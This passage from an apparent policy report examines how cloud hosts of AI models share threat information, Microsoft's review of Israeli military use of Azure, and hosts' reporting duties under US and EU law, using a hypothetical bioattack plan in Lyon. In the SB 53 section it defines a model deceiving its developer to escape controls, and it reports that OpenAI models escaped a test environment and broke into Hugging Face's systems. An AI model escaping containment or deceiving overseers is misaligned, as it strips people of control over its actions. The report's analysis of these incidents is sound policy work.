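Other groups are planning their own channels for sharing threat information. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance had proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes plans for a centre that would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that biology needs particular attention because companies and the government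 have an established way to exchange information about cyberattacks but not about biological misuse.

### Customer confidentiality and privacy

Hosts have promised to protect customers' conversations. AWS's permission to share a customer's usage information covers only the model's developer, not other hosts such as Google or Microsoft.

Hosts can partly answer this objection by sharing information that contains no customer text. Microsoft recognised the state-linked groups by their servers, and Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts partly through payment methods and timing. A bank might be more willing to let its host warn other providers about a suspicious server than to let it share the bank's prompt about a merger.

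Hashes are less clear because a host calculates them from the customer's text, and the published terms don't specify whether a hash counts as the customer's content. Another company can't turn a hash back into a prompt, but it can hash a sentence it already has and check for a match. If the sentence names a planned merger, a match reveals something confidential.

Privacy law applies even when hosts leave out the text, since a payment card or network address can identify a person. Under European law, network security is a legitimate reason to handle personal data, which helps a host justify a narrow warning about an attack. A host would find it harder to justify sending competitors details of 6,000 accounts when all but three are innocent.

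The hosts could reduce that problem with existing cryptographic methods that compare two lists and reveal only the entries on both. In the invented example, a host would learn that its customer's payment card also appears on another host's list, but nothing about customers who appear on only one. The Forum's published updates don't describe such a system. The comparison would fail if the attacker used three different cards and servers.

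Information that matches across providers can still point to the wrong person. Several companies may send requests through the same server, and a consultant may legitimately work for the same client through two clouds. If three hosts automatically suspended every match, one mistake could cut an innocent company off from all of them. Microsoft's principle of letting the other provider check the evidence for itself reduces this risk if that provider has kept enough evidence.

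### Competition law

Agreements between competitors draw scrutiny under American antitrust law because they can be used to raise prices or exclude rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same cloud customers. If they agreed to refuse service to a customer, that customer might accuse them of an illegal boycott.

Just Security argues that this fear is a central reason AI companies don't cooperate more. Company lawyers can't quickly tell researchers what they may discuss with competitors, and formal advice from the government often takes months. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that cautious companies may give up on cooperation just because they think enforcers might object.

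In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked for clear guidance, particularly on distillation, about what companies can share under antitrust and export control law.

Companies had a similar fear about sharing information on cyberattacks. In 2014 the two agencies said antitrust law should not prevent them from sharing legitimate information, and Congress added legal protection the following year. Agency guidance alone would leave some risk, because private companies and states can bring their own antitrust cases.

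A proposed law would extend this approach to AI. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it on 23 July 2026, with a matching proposal in the House of Representatives. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies accused of breaking antitrust law could defend themselves by proving that:

- they shared the information in good faith;
- they did so exclusively to address one of the AI security risks listed in the bill;
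- the recipient used it for that purpose and had controls to limit other uses.

The bill would probably protect a warning about the split campaign, because the listed risks include help with offensive cyber weapons, but probably not a warning about Storm-2139's sexual images. Its protection for information sharing specifically excludes boycotts, so hosts would still need to be careful about agreeing to ban a customer together. The bill addresses only antitrust law, so a customer could still sue over a broken promise of confidentiality. It does not require companies to share anything.

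Just Security's case for the bill comes from people at the Law Reform Institute. They disclose that the institute developed an earlier proposal, advised the sponsors' offices and supports the bill.

Much of the opposition is to a different kind of cooperation: agreements to slow AI development. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and permission to jointly limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration's accusation in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* also concerned a coordinated slowdown. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered a question about slowing releases rejected an exemption but saw value in official guidance.

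The Senate bill would protect both information sharing and coordinated delays, so opposition to delays could also block the less controversial protection for information sharing. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that supporters had also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

Antitrust law probably explains why companies do not act jointly better than it explains why they do not warn each other. Microsoft gave OpenAI information about five groups without a special antitrust exemption, and Anthropic has shared indicators with both AI companies and cloud providers. The companies did not announce an agreement about whom to ban in either case. A host could likewise send its evidence to another host and let that host decide what to do.

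### Rivalry

A warning can also give a competitor commercial information. If AWS told Google that a large bank had set off a misuse alarm while using Claude, Google would learn that the bank bought Claude from AWS, and perhaps roughly how much it used. The Forum's restrictions on use are meant to stop Google from passing this to its sales staff. AWS could also leave out the bank's name and send only the address of the suspicious server.

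Copying threatens every company that sells access to its own models, which may be why Anthropic, Google and OpenAI worked together on it. Their cooperation is weak evidence that they would also warn each other about someone planning a fraud or asking about weapons, because the victims in those cases are usually outside the companies.

Hosts and developers can also have different interests when a model is copied. AWS added Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to Bedrock 13 days before Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot of copying Claude. AWS earns money from both models, so it has less to lose than Anthropic if customers move from Claude to Kimi.

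## Microsoft's review of Israeli military use of Azure

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some Azure storage and AI services without opening any of the ministry's files. Microsoft had worked with the Israeli military for decades, so it already knew who the customer was and only had to find out what it was doing.

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military was making heavy use of AI through Azure, including OpenAI's models. In August The Guardian and two partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Only the first allegation involves another company's models. The second is about data storage and would be just as serious if Azure offered no AI.

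### OpenAI models in the war

For the AP, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, used internal company data to measure how the military's use of Azure grew after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023:

- In March 2024 the military used nearly 200 times as much Microsoft and OpenAI AI as just before the attack.
- By July 2024 the data it stored with Microsoft had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes, or 13,600 terabytes.
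- Its use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

The first figure combines the two companies' AI. It also has no starting level, so it could describe a customer whose requests rose from 100 a day to 20,000 or from 10,000 a day to two million. The data did not show which OpenAI models the military used.

An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by incorrect machine translations of Arabic, but the AP did not trace any to an OpenAI model.

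Israel's military would not answer detailed questions about commercial AI. It said that its analysts and senior officers independently examine possible targets. It also said that AI had made its intelligence more accurate and often helped to limit civilian casualties. Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military.

### Whose rules applied, and what OpenAI could check

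OpenAI's answer could be true even if the military used its models every day, because the military bought them from Microsoft.

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited customers from using its products to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people. The policy also banned military use in general until January 2024, when OpenAI changed it (The Intercept, 2024) to allow some national security uses. The peak in the AP's data came two months later.

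But the ministry probably never had to accept that policy. Microsoft (2025) said the ministry's use of its technology was subject to Microsoft's own terms, acceptable use policy and AI Code of Conduct, and did not mention OpenAI's rules. The April 2025 version of the code prohibits persistent tracking of people through their personal data without their valid consent. This rule has no exception for governments, although a nearby rule on inferring traits such as religion does. Transcribing intercepted calls to follow people's movements would therefore seem to break the code, but all the use the AP measured came before this version.

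Microsoft could also question customers before selling them the models, because its earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required customers to register and allowed only approved ones to use the service. Microsoft has not published what the ministry wrote in its registration, if it registered.

OpenAI had no way to check for itself. In March 2024, the month of the peak, Microsoft (2024) promised customers that it would not disclose their Azure OpenAI prompts and responses to third parties. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI learned more about this customer from the AP than from Microsoft. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft about the account, but neither company has said that OpenAI did, and none of Microsoft's three public statements about its reviews mentions OpenAI.

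Microsoft's ordinary abuse monitoring might not have caught the problem either. Classifiers flag harmful text, and most intercepted calls are ordinary conversations about things like work, family or dinner. A request to translate one looks harmless because the possible violation is in how the military got the recording and what it does with the translation. It isn't public whether Israel's defense ministry was exempt from this monitoring.

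### Phone calls stored in the Netherlands

The Guardian published the second allegation on 6 August 2025 with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It concerned Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

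In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Engineers from both organisations then worked on it. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Previously the unit could store the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers.

By July 2025, according to the leaked documents, Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's stored calls had helped plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

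Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military first said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication, the military added that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which appears to conflict with what Microsoft found the following month.

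### The two reviews

Microsoft had already completed one review by then. *Microsoft Gaza accusations* (Combs, 2025) reported that employees had been protesting for months and that several had interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Press reports on Azure and AI, and concerns from employees and the public | The Guardian's report of 6 August 2025 |
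| Who carried it out | Microsoft, with an outside law firm | The law firm Covington & Burling, with a technical consulting firm |
| What they examined | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, among other records |
| Result | 15 May 2025: no evidence of harm or of broken terms | 25 September 2025: evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report |
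| Action | None announced | Some storage and AI services disabled |

*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that when Microsoft announced the first result of its review, it publicly acknowledged selling advanced AI to the Israeli military during the war. Microsoft also disclosed that it had given the Israeli government limited emergency help to find hostages after the October attack. It approved some requests for this help and refused others, so it presumably knew what each was for, but it did not claim to know this about the ministry's ordinary purchases.

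Microsoft acknowledged that its first review could not cover what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. Neither gap explains why the review missed the stored calls, which, according to The Guardian, were on Azure.

Microsoft opened the second review on 15 August and announced the first findings six weeks later. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft has not listed the subscriptions, so it is unclear whether the unit lost access to any OpenAI model.

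It is also unclear how firmly Microsoft concluded that the unit had broken its rules. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian story, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, sources told The Guardian that late the previous week Microsoft had told Israeli officials about a violation. In the part of the letter to the ministry that The Forward quoted, an executive was more cautious, writing only that Microsoft had found evidence for "elements of the Guardian's reporting".

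Microsoft then gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. This is a sensible way to investigate without reading files, because the host needs enough evidence to justify a suspension, and the customer, who can open the files, has to supply any further evidence. Microsoft does not mention a reply from the ministry.

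### What business records could establish

Microsoft could learn from its own records which services the ministry bought, how much it used them, when its use grew and in which country it stored the data. But the amount of data does not show what was stored. The Guardian estimated that the 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands would hold about 200 million hours of audio. The same space could hold 11.5 million hours of drone video at one gigabyte an hour, or backups of office computers.

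Emails and meeting notes are more useful because people write down what a project is for. According to the leaked documents, Unit 8200 told Microsoft it wanted to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. An intelligence source said managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary also heard that the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that it was "pretty clear" what the files were.

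The reviewers could not find out whose calls the unit had recorded, or which recordings it used to choose a target, unless someone had written it down. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) criticises the inquiry for not establishing what data the military stored and how it used them. Microsoft's evidence may justify ending a contract, but it can't show whether Azure helped to kill anyone.

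Smith said The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. That only partly explains why The Guardian found what Microsoft had not. Much of the newspaper's evidence came from Microsoft's own documents, and the company presumably held many of them in May, when it reported finding nothing. Microsoft could also have checked the ministry's storage bills without accessing customer content.

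The first reviewers may not have known what to look for, since Microsoft described the August allegations as "additional and precise". Staff in Israel may also have kept quiet. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Some employees there may have been legally unable to speak, because people with security clearances can be forbidden to tell a manager abroad what a project is for. Microsoft has since promised to review how it handles security clearances in certain countries.

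Microsoft cites privacy, rather than a technical obstacle, as its reason for not opening the files. Its rules let staff read flagged prompts to OpenAI's models, and it had saved prompts available in the Storm-2139 case, which began with stolen keys. But Smith said Microsoft does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation". There is a good argument for this restraint, because no ministry, bank or newspaper could trust Microsoft with its files if a newspaper report were enough for the company to open a government's. But the same restraint protects a customer that wants to hide misuse, as long as it is careful about what it tells Microsoft.

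### The response to the cut-off

Employees and rights groups had wanted Microsoft to do more than cut off a few subscriptions. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision "an important first step" and asked Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including for military purposes. In July 2025, before the second review, 60 investors with $80 million in shares asked Microsoft to examine how it monitors customers who misuse AI.

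Cutting off the unit may have done little to stop the surveillance. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to AWS, and neither the military nor Amazon answered the newspaper's questions. Microsoft knew of these reports, since it mentions a planned move to a competitor in its summary, but it does not say whether it contacted that competitor. Microsoft's promise to notify other AI providers about hacking groups does not clearly cover a government customer storing its own files.

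Amazon and Google were already supplying the Israeli military under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. As part of the contract, they agreed to build data centres in Israel. According to The Decoder, this was meant to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach.

### Developments in 2026

On 7 May 2026, EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. Days later, Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after the internal investigation, and that several managers responsible for governance had also left. Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary.

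Microsoft closed the inquiry in June. It published a short summary instead of Covington's full findings, which it said had not changed since September. The summary does not mention the departures in Israel. According to Microsoft, the company would:

- check national security contracts more thoroughly before signing them;
- review its oversight of employees' security clearances;
- re-examine its policies when a project or a conflict changes;
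- train employees on acceptable use and when to raise questions;
- give them more ways to report concerns, including anonymously.

The new reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, may matter most, because an engineer who works with a customer every day can learn things that billing records don't show. None of the five measures gives Microsoft a new way to inspect a customer's data, and none involves the developers whose models it sells. Microsoft's summary still lists Azure AI services, including translation, among the products it provides to the ministry.

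The protests continued. On 1 July, ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to act. *Politico* (2026), a summary of a Politico story in the Russian newspaper AiF, reported on 7 December that rights organisations were again accusing Microsoft of helping Israel monitor Palestinians.

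The restrictions have also reportedly complicated a US prosecution. Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack, asked a US court to stop the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors are using as evidence, according to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*.

Globes reported in May that the ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for desktop software. The ministry's technology units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

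## What the law requires of a host

Under US law, a host that learns of child sexual abuse images on its service must report them. US law appears to impose no similar duty on a host that discovers a customer planning a cyberattack or a biological attack. Newer AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require the model's developer, rather than the host, to report serious incidents, and most of that duty begins only after someone has suffered harm. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a host to report a planned attack, though it may not cover a service like Bedrock.

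### Reporting child sexual abuse without having to look for it

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a company to report an apparent offence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of it. The duty has long covered sexual images of children. The *REPORT Act* (2024) extended it to child sex trafficking and online enticement.

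A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The limits for smaller companies are $600,000 and $850,000. Before 2024, the limits were $150,000 and $300,000 for companies of any size, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

Hosts almost certainly fall under this law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* applies it to any "remote computing service", which federal law defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public over a network (GovInfo). Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Foundry all fit that description.

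The law expressly does not require a company to monitor its customers or search for abuse. If a company learns that someone may be planning an offence involving such images, it may report this but doesn't have to. It also decides what to put in a report, and can leave out the suspect's email address, network address and location.

Congress had a constitutional reason not to require searches. The US Constitution limits government searches, and a company ordered to search might count as a government agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google had acted as a private company when it scanned a customer's files, partly because the law required Google to report abuse but not to look for it. If Congress ordered hosts to scan, defendants could ask courts to throw out the resulting evidence.

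The duty to report applies mostly to pictures and videos, because the image offences don't cover written descriptions. In Permiso's 2024 experiment with a leaked AWS key, some of the thieves' conversations with Claude described the sexual abuse of children. AWS would probably have had no duty to report those conversations even if it had read them, unless they concerned a real child.

### How Bedrock's terms apply the duty

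AWS checks Bedrock for abuse images, though the law doesn't require it to look for them. AWS states in its terms and documentation that it "may" report what it finds, but once its staff have confirmed an image, it has actual knowledge and must report it. It is less clear whether an automatic flag that nobody has checked also counts as knowledge.

AWS changed this part of its terms on 1 June 2026. Under the old wording, preserved by ConductAtlas, customers agreed that AWS could report an image once its software had detected apparent abuse. The new wording also lets AWS review the image before reporting it. AWS did not explain the change, but reviewing images first should reduce false reports.

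Having an employee look at an image before reporting it can also protect the evidence, because it avoids the question of whether an investigator needs a warrant to open the file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images and reported them without any employee opening them. An investigator then opened them without a warrant, and a federal appeals court ruled that this was an illegal search. The court in *Miller* had reached the opposite result on similar facts, so the law varies across the country.

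After filing a report, a host must preserve the report's contents for a year. This overrides the usual 30-day limit on stored Bedrock conversations, which AWS's June terms applied "unless otherwise required by law". AWS also warns customers that they may have their own legal duties. A company that runs an image app on Bedrock may also be a provider under section 2258A, and it knows which user uploaded a reported image.

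The developer has to report material only if it knows about it. Anthropic doesn't receive the images that customers send to Claude on Bedrock, so any duty to report them would fall on AWS. On Foundry, Anthropic operates Claude and checks the text for misuse, so the duty would more likely fall on Anthropic.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC more than a million reports of suspected abuse images connected with AI, and nearly all of them were wrong. The reports came from Amazon's scans of public web pages before it trained its own models, and did not involve Bedrock customers. The figures below come from Amazon.

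| Amazon's reports for 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports of suspected abuse material | 1,120,171 |
| Reports from scans of training data | 1,098,047 |
| Training-data reports that staff later confirmed | 4,376 |
| Training-data reports that Amazon withdrew | 1,093,671 |

Amazon reported suspected material in its training data before people had checked it, and about one report in 250 was correct. The mistakes did not harm its models, because it had removed all the suspected material before training.

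The reports were also hard to use. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reported in January that Amazon had not told NCMEC where the material came from, which could stop police from finding offenders and victims. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, called the reports "inactionable", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. She said other companies' AI-related reports had included information police could use. Amazon replied that because of how it obtained the data, it didn't have the details a useful report needs.

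That reply was only partly right, because Amazon later gave NCMEC the web addresses of the 4,376 confirmed items. Amazon also says that its detection is now more accurate and that it will include such details in future reports when it has them. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* confirms that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026. But for 2025, NCMEC named Amazon's AI business among 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to identify where the offence occurred.

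The reports also distorted the public picture of AI abuse. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Without Amazon's 1.1 million, the 2025 figure is about 400,000, still six times the 2024 figure. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* found that nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse images. But more than 182,000 reports in 2025 did involve people who possessed, made or tried to make such images.

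Amazon doesn't publish the number of reports that come from Bedrock. Subtracting reports about training data from Amazon's total leaves 22,124. Amazon says Amazon Photos reported 21,437 images, so if each image was a separate report, all its other services produced only about 690, most of them after tips from hotlines such as NCMEC. Bedrock therefore probably produced very few reports in 2025. That could mean that few customers send such images or that Bedrock's checks miss them.

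Section 2258A penalizes companies for failing to report but not for reporting carelessly, so a cautious company has reason to report everything. A law on biological or cyber misuse that copied this design could have the same effect.

### A planned attack in Lyon

In a hypothetical case, a company uses Claude Fable 5.2 through Bedrock to run a study app, which it sells in France and the United States. A classifier flags one user, and an AWS reviewer reads the stored conversations. Over nine days, the user has asked how to grow a dangerous bacterium, how to keep it alive in the air and which railway stations in Lyon are busiest at eight in the morning. The reviewer confirms that he is trying to plan an attack. Claude has refused most of the questions, and nobody has been hurt.

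AWS has a contractual right to suspend the company. It might also want to report the company to the police or Anthropic, but federal privacy law limits what it can tell them. A company that stores or processes the public's communications generally may not knowingly disclose their contents to anyone, according to the U.S. Code (2010).

One exception allows disclosure to American authorities if the company believes in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. AWS could therefore give the conversations to the FBI, though the exception doesn't require it to. AWS might then have to rely on the FBI to pass the text to the French police.

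There is no such emergency exception for telling Anthropic. Federal law is much looser about account and usage records, which may be why AWS's terms let it share a customer's usage with a developer but not the customer's content. AWS could probably share the text with the customer's consent. The ban doesn't cover companies that have permission to read the text for purposes other than storage or processing. Fable customers have agreed to let AWS look for misuse, so a lawyer could argue that the ban doesn't protect them, but AWS's promise to keep their text from developers still would.

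American criminal law does not require a host to report a customer's misuse of another company's model. Hiding someone else's serious federal crime is an offence, but courts generally require an active step to conceal it, so AWS could close the customer's account and tell nobody without committing that offence.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires "frontier developers" to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duty covers only incidents that involve the company's own models.

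Anthropic would therefore have to report an incident involving Fable, assuming the model is above the threshold, but AWS would not. The result is odd for Google, which is both a developer and a host. Google would have to report an incident its reviewers found involving a large enough Gemini model, but not the same kind of incident found in a conversation with Claude.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

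- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behaviour don't count.

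The second comes closest to the Lyon plan. Expert help with a biological weapon can be a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the law also requires that harm has resulted, and none has in Lyon, so Anthropic would have nothing to report even if it had read every conversation itself.

A 24-hour deadline also applies to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would not cover a man choosing a railway station unless his case already qualified as a critical safety incident.

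In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argued that OpenAI might have had no duty to report this, since three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm and the fourth has several conditions that are hard to prove. A state official later told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. On that reading, a conversation about a future attack almost certainly wouldn't meet it either.

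AWS could still choose to use California's reporting channel, because members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. However, the Lyon plan would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and the channel described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* was set up for incident reports and developers' risk assessments, not for tips about a suspect. The FBI would therefore be a better choice.

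California may widen the law, but the proposed changes are not yet in force. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the governor's office on 18 November, announces recommendations for broader incident reporting and for a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. It refers to AI companies and developers but does not mention cloud hosts. An order to shut down Claude would still have to reach AWS's machines, as Anthropic's request did when it withdrew Fable 5 in June.

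### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Like California's, it requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *AI policy overview New York*.

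EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that by mid-November the attorney general had set up a dedicated team to enforce the law and large developers could already register.

New York defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so the Lyon plan wouldn't count there either. The legislature had passed a broader definition in 2025, which might have covered the plan because it included unauthorised use of a model if the use provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor asked for changes before signing, and an amending bill published by the New York State Senate replaced the whole text.

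Illinois has passed a similar law with the same definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as the states that have enacted such laws.

Even after an attack, the host's exclusion could delay a report. Suppose the man in Lyon had used Fable's answers to injure 60 people. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, Anthropic's 72 hours to report would begin when it determined that an incident had occurred or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had. AWS would have the conversations that linked the attack to Claude. If AWS told only the police, the 72 hours might not begin for weeks.

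### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act calls the company responsible for a general-purpose model its "provider", meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The US law on child abuse uses the same word for hosts. Amazon sells Claude under Anthropic's name, so Anthropic is the provider under the AI Act.

Under the EU AI Act, a host can become a provider if it changes a model enough. In guidance from July 2025, the European Commission suggested a threshold: the change must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Running Claude on Bedrock falls far below that threshold. The Act's duties for distributors apply to finished AI systems, not to the models behind them.

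Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
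- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds deadlines for a first report. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, as have Anthropic and OpenAI, but the three hosts' reporting commitments apply to their own models.

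The plan in Lyon has not led to any of these results, so Anthropic would have no incident to report. But the Code treats help with biological weapons as a risk that developers must assess, so Anthropic would want to know about the case. Developers who sign the Code also promise to tell outsiders how to report serious incidents to them. AWS can use that channel but doesn't have to.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. The Commission's power to impose fines was due to begin in August 2026.

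### A threat to life under the Digital Services Act

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act fits the Lyon case much better. If a hosting service learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or courts in the EU country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. This includes crimes that have not happened yet but are likely to. The rule has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024.

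A man who asks how to spread a bacterium and when a station is busiest would clearly raise that suspicion. It is less clear whether Bedrock is a hosting service, which the Act defines as one that stores information a customer provides, at the customer's request.

Whether Article 18 covers a conversation may depend on the model. AWS stores nothing that customers send to Claude Opus 4.8, so Article 18 probably doesn't cover those conversations. AWS does store conversations with Fable 5.2, but mainly because Anthropic requires it. AWS could argue that the customer never asked for storage, and a French prosecutor could answer that the customer chose the setting that allows it. No court seems to have decided the point.

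Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer keeps its conversations in storage that it rents from AWS. That is ordinary cloud hosting, so Article 18 would apply more clearly than in the other arrangements. But AWS also knows less here than in the others, because its staff don't read the conversations and may never become aware of the plan.

The table shows how each law would apply to the plan in Lyon.

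| Law | Who must report | In force | Does the plan count? | Deadline | Must AWS report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer | Since January 2026 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
| RAISE Act | Developer | From January 2027 | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Since August 2025 | No | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No |
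| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting service | Since February 2024 | Yes | Promptly | Unclear |

If the man were planning a cyberattack instead, most of the answers would stay the same. Article 18 would still apply to an attack on a hospital's systems that could kill patients, but not to the theft of a shipping company's customer list. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud companies to report serious cyber incidents that affect their own services, with a first warning within 24 hours. A customer using Claude to attack someone else would not normally trigger this requirement.

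### The American draft rule on foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to check the identity of every foreign customer, much as banks do, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would have had to collect at least each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

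The department did not finish the rule before the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order behind the section on AI training, but he left in place the order behind the identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021. The department could still complete the identity-check section, but it had not done so by late 2025.

The rule might not have covered Bedrock anyway. It concerned services that let customers run software they choose, such as rented servers, but a Bedrock customer who sends questions to Claude uses a model that AWS has already set up. The reporting duty was even narrower and covered only training a model.

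In the Lyon case, AWS would have verified the name and address of the company that made the app, but learned nothing about the man. Identity checks also do little against stolen accounts. Some of the keys in the Storm-2139 case came from American companies, which would not have needed checking. The checks would have worked best against a foreign group that opened cloud accounts under false names, such as the resellers involved in copying Claude.

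### What researchers have proposed

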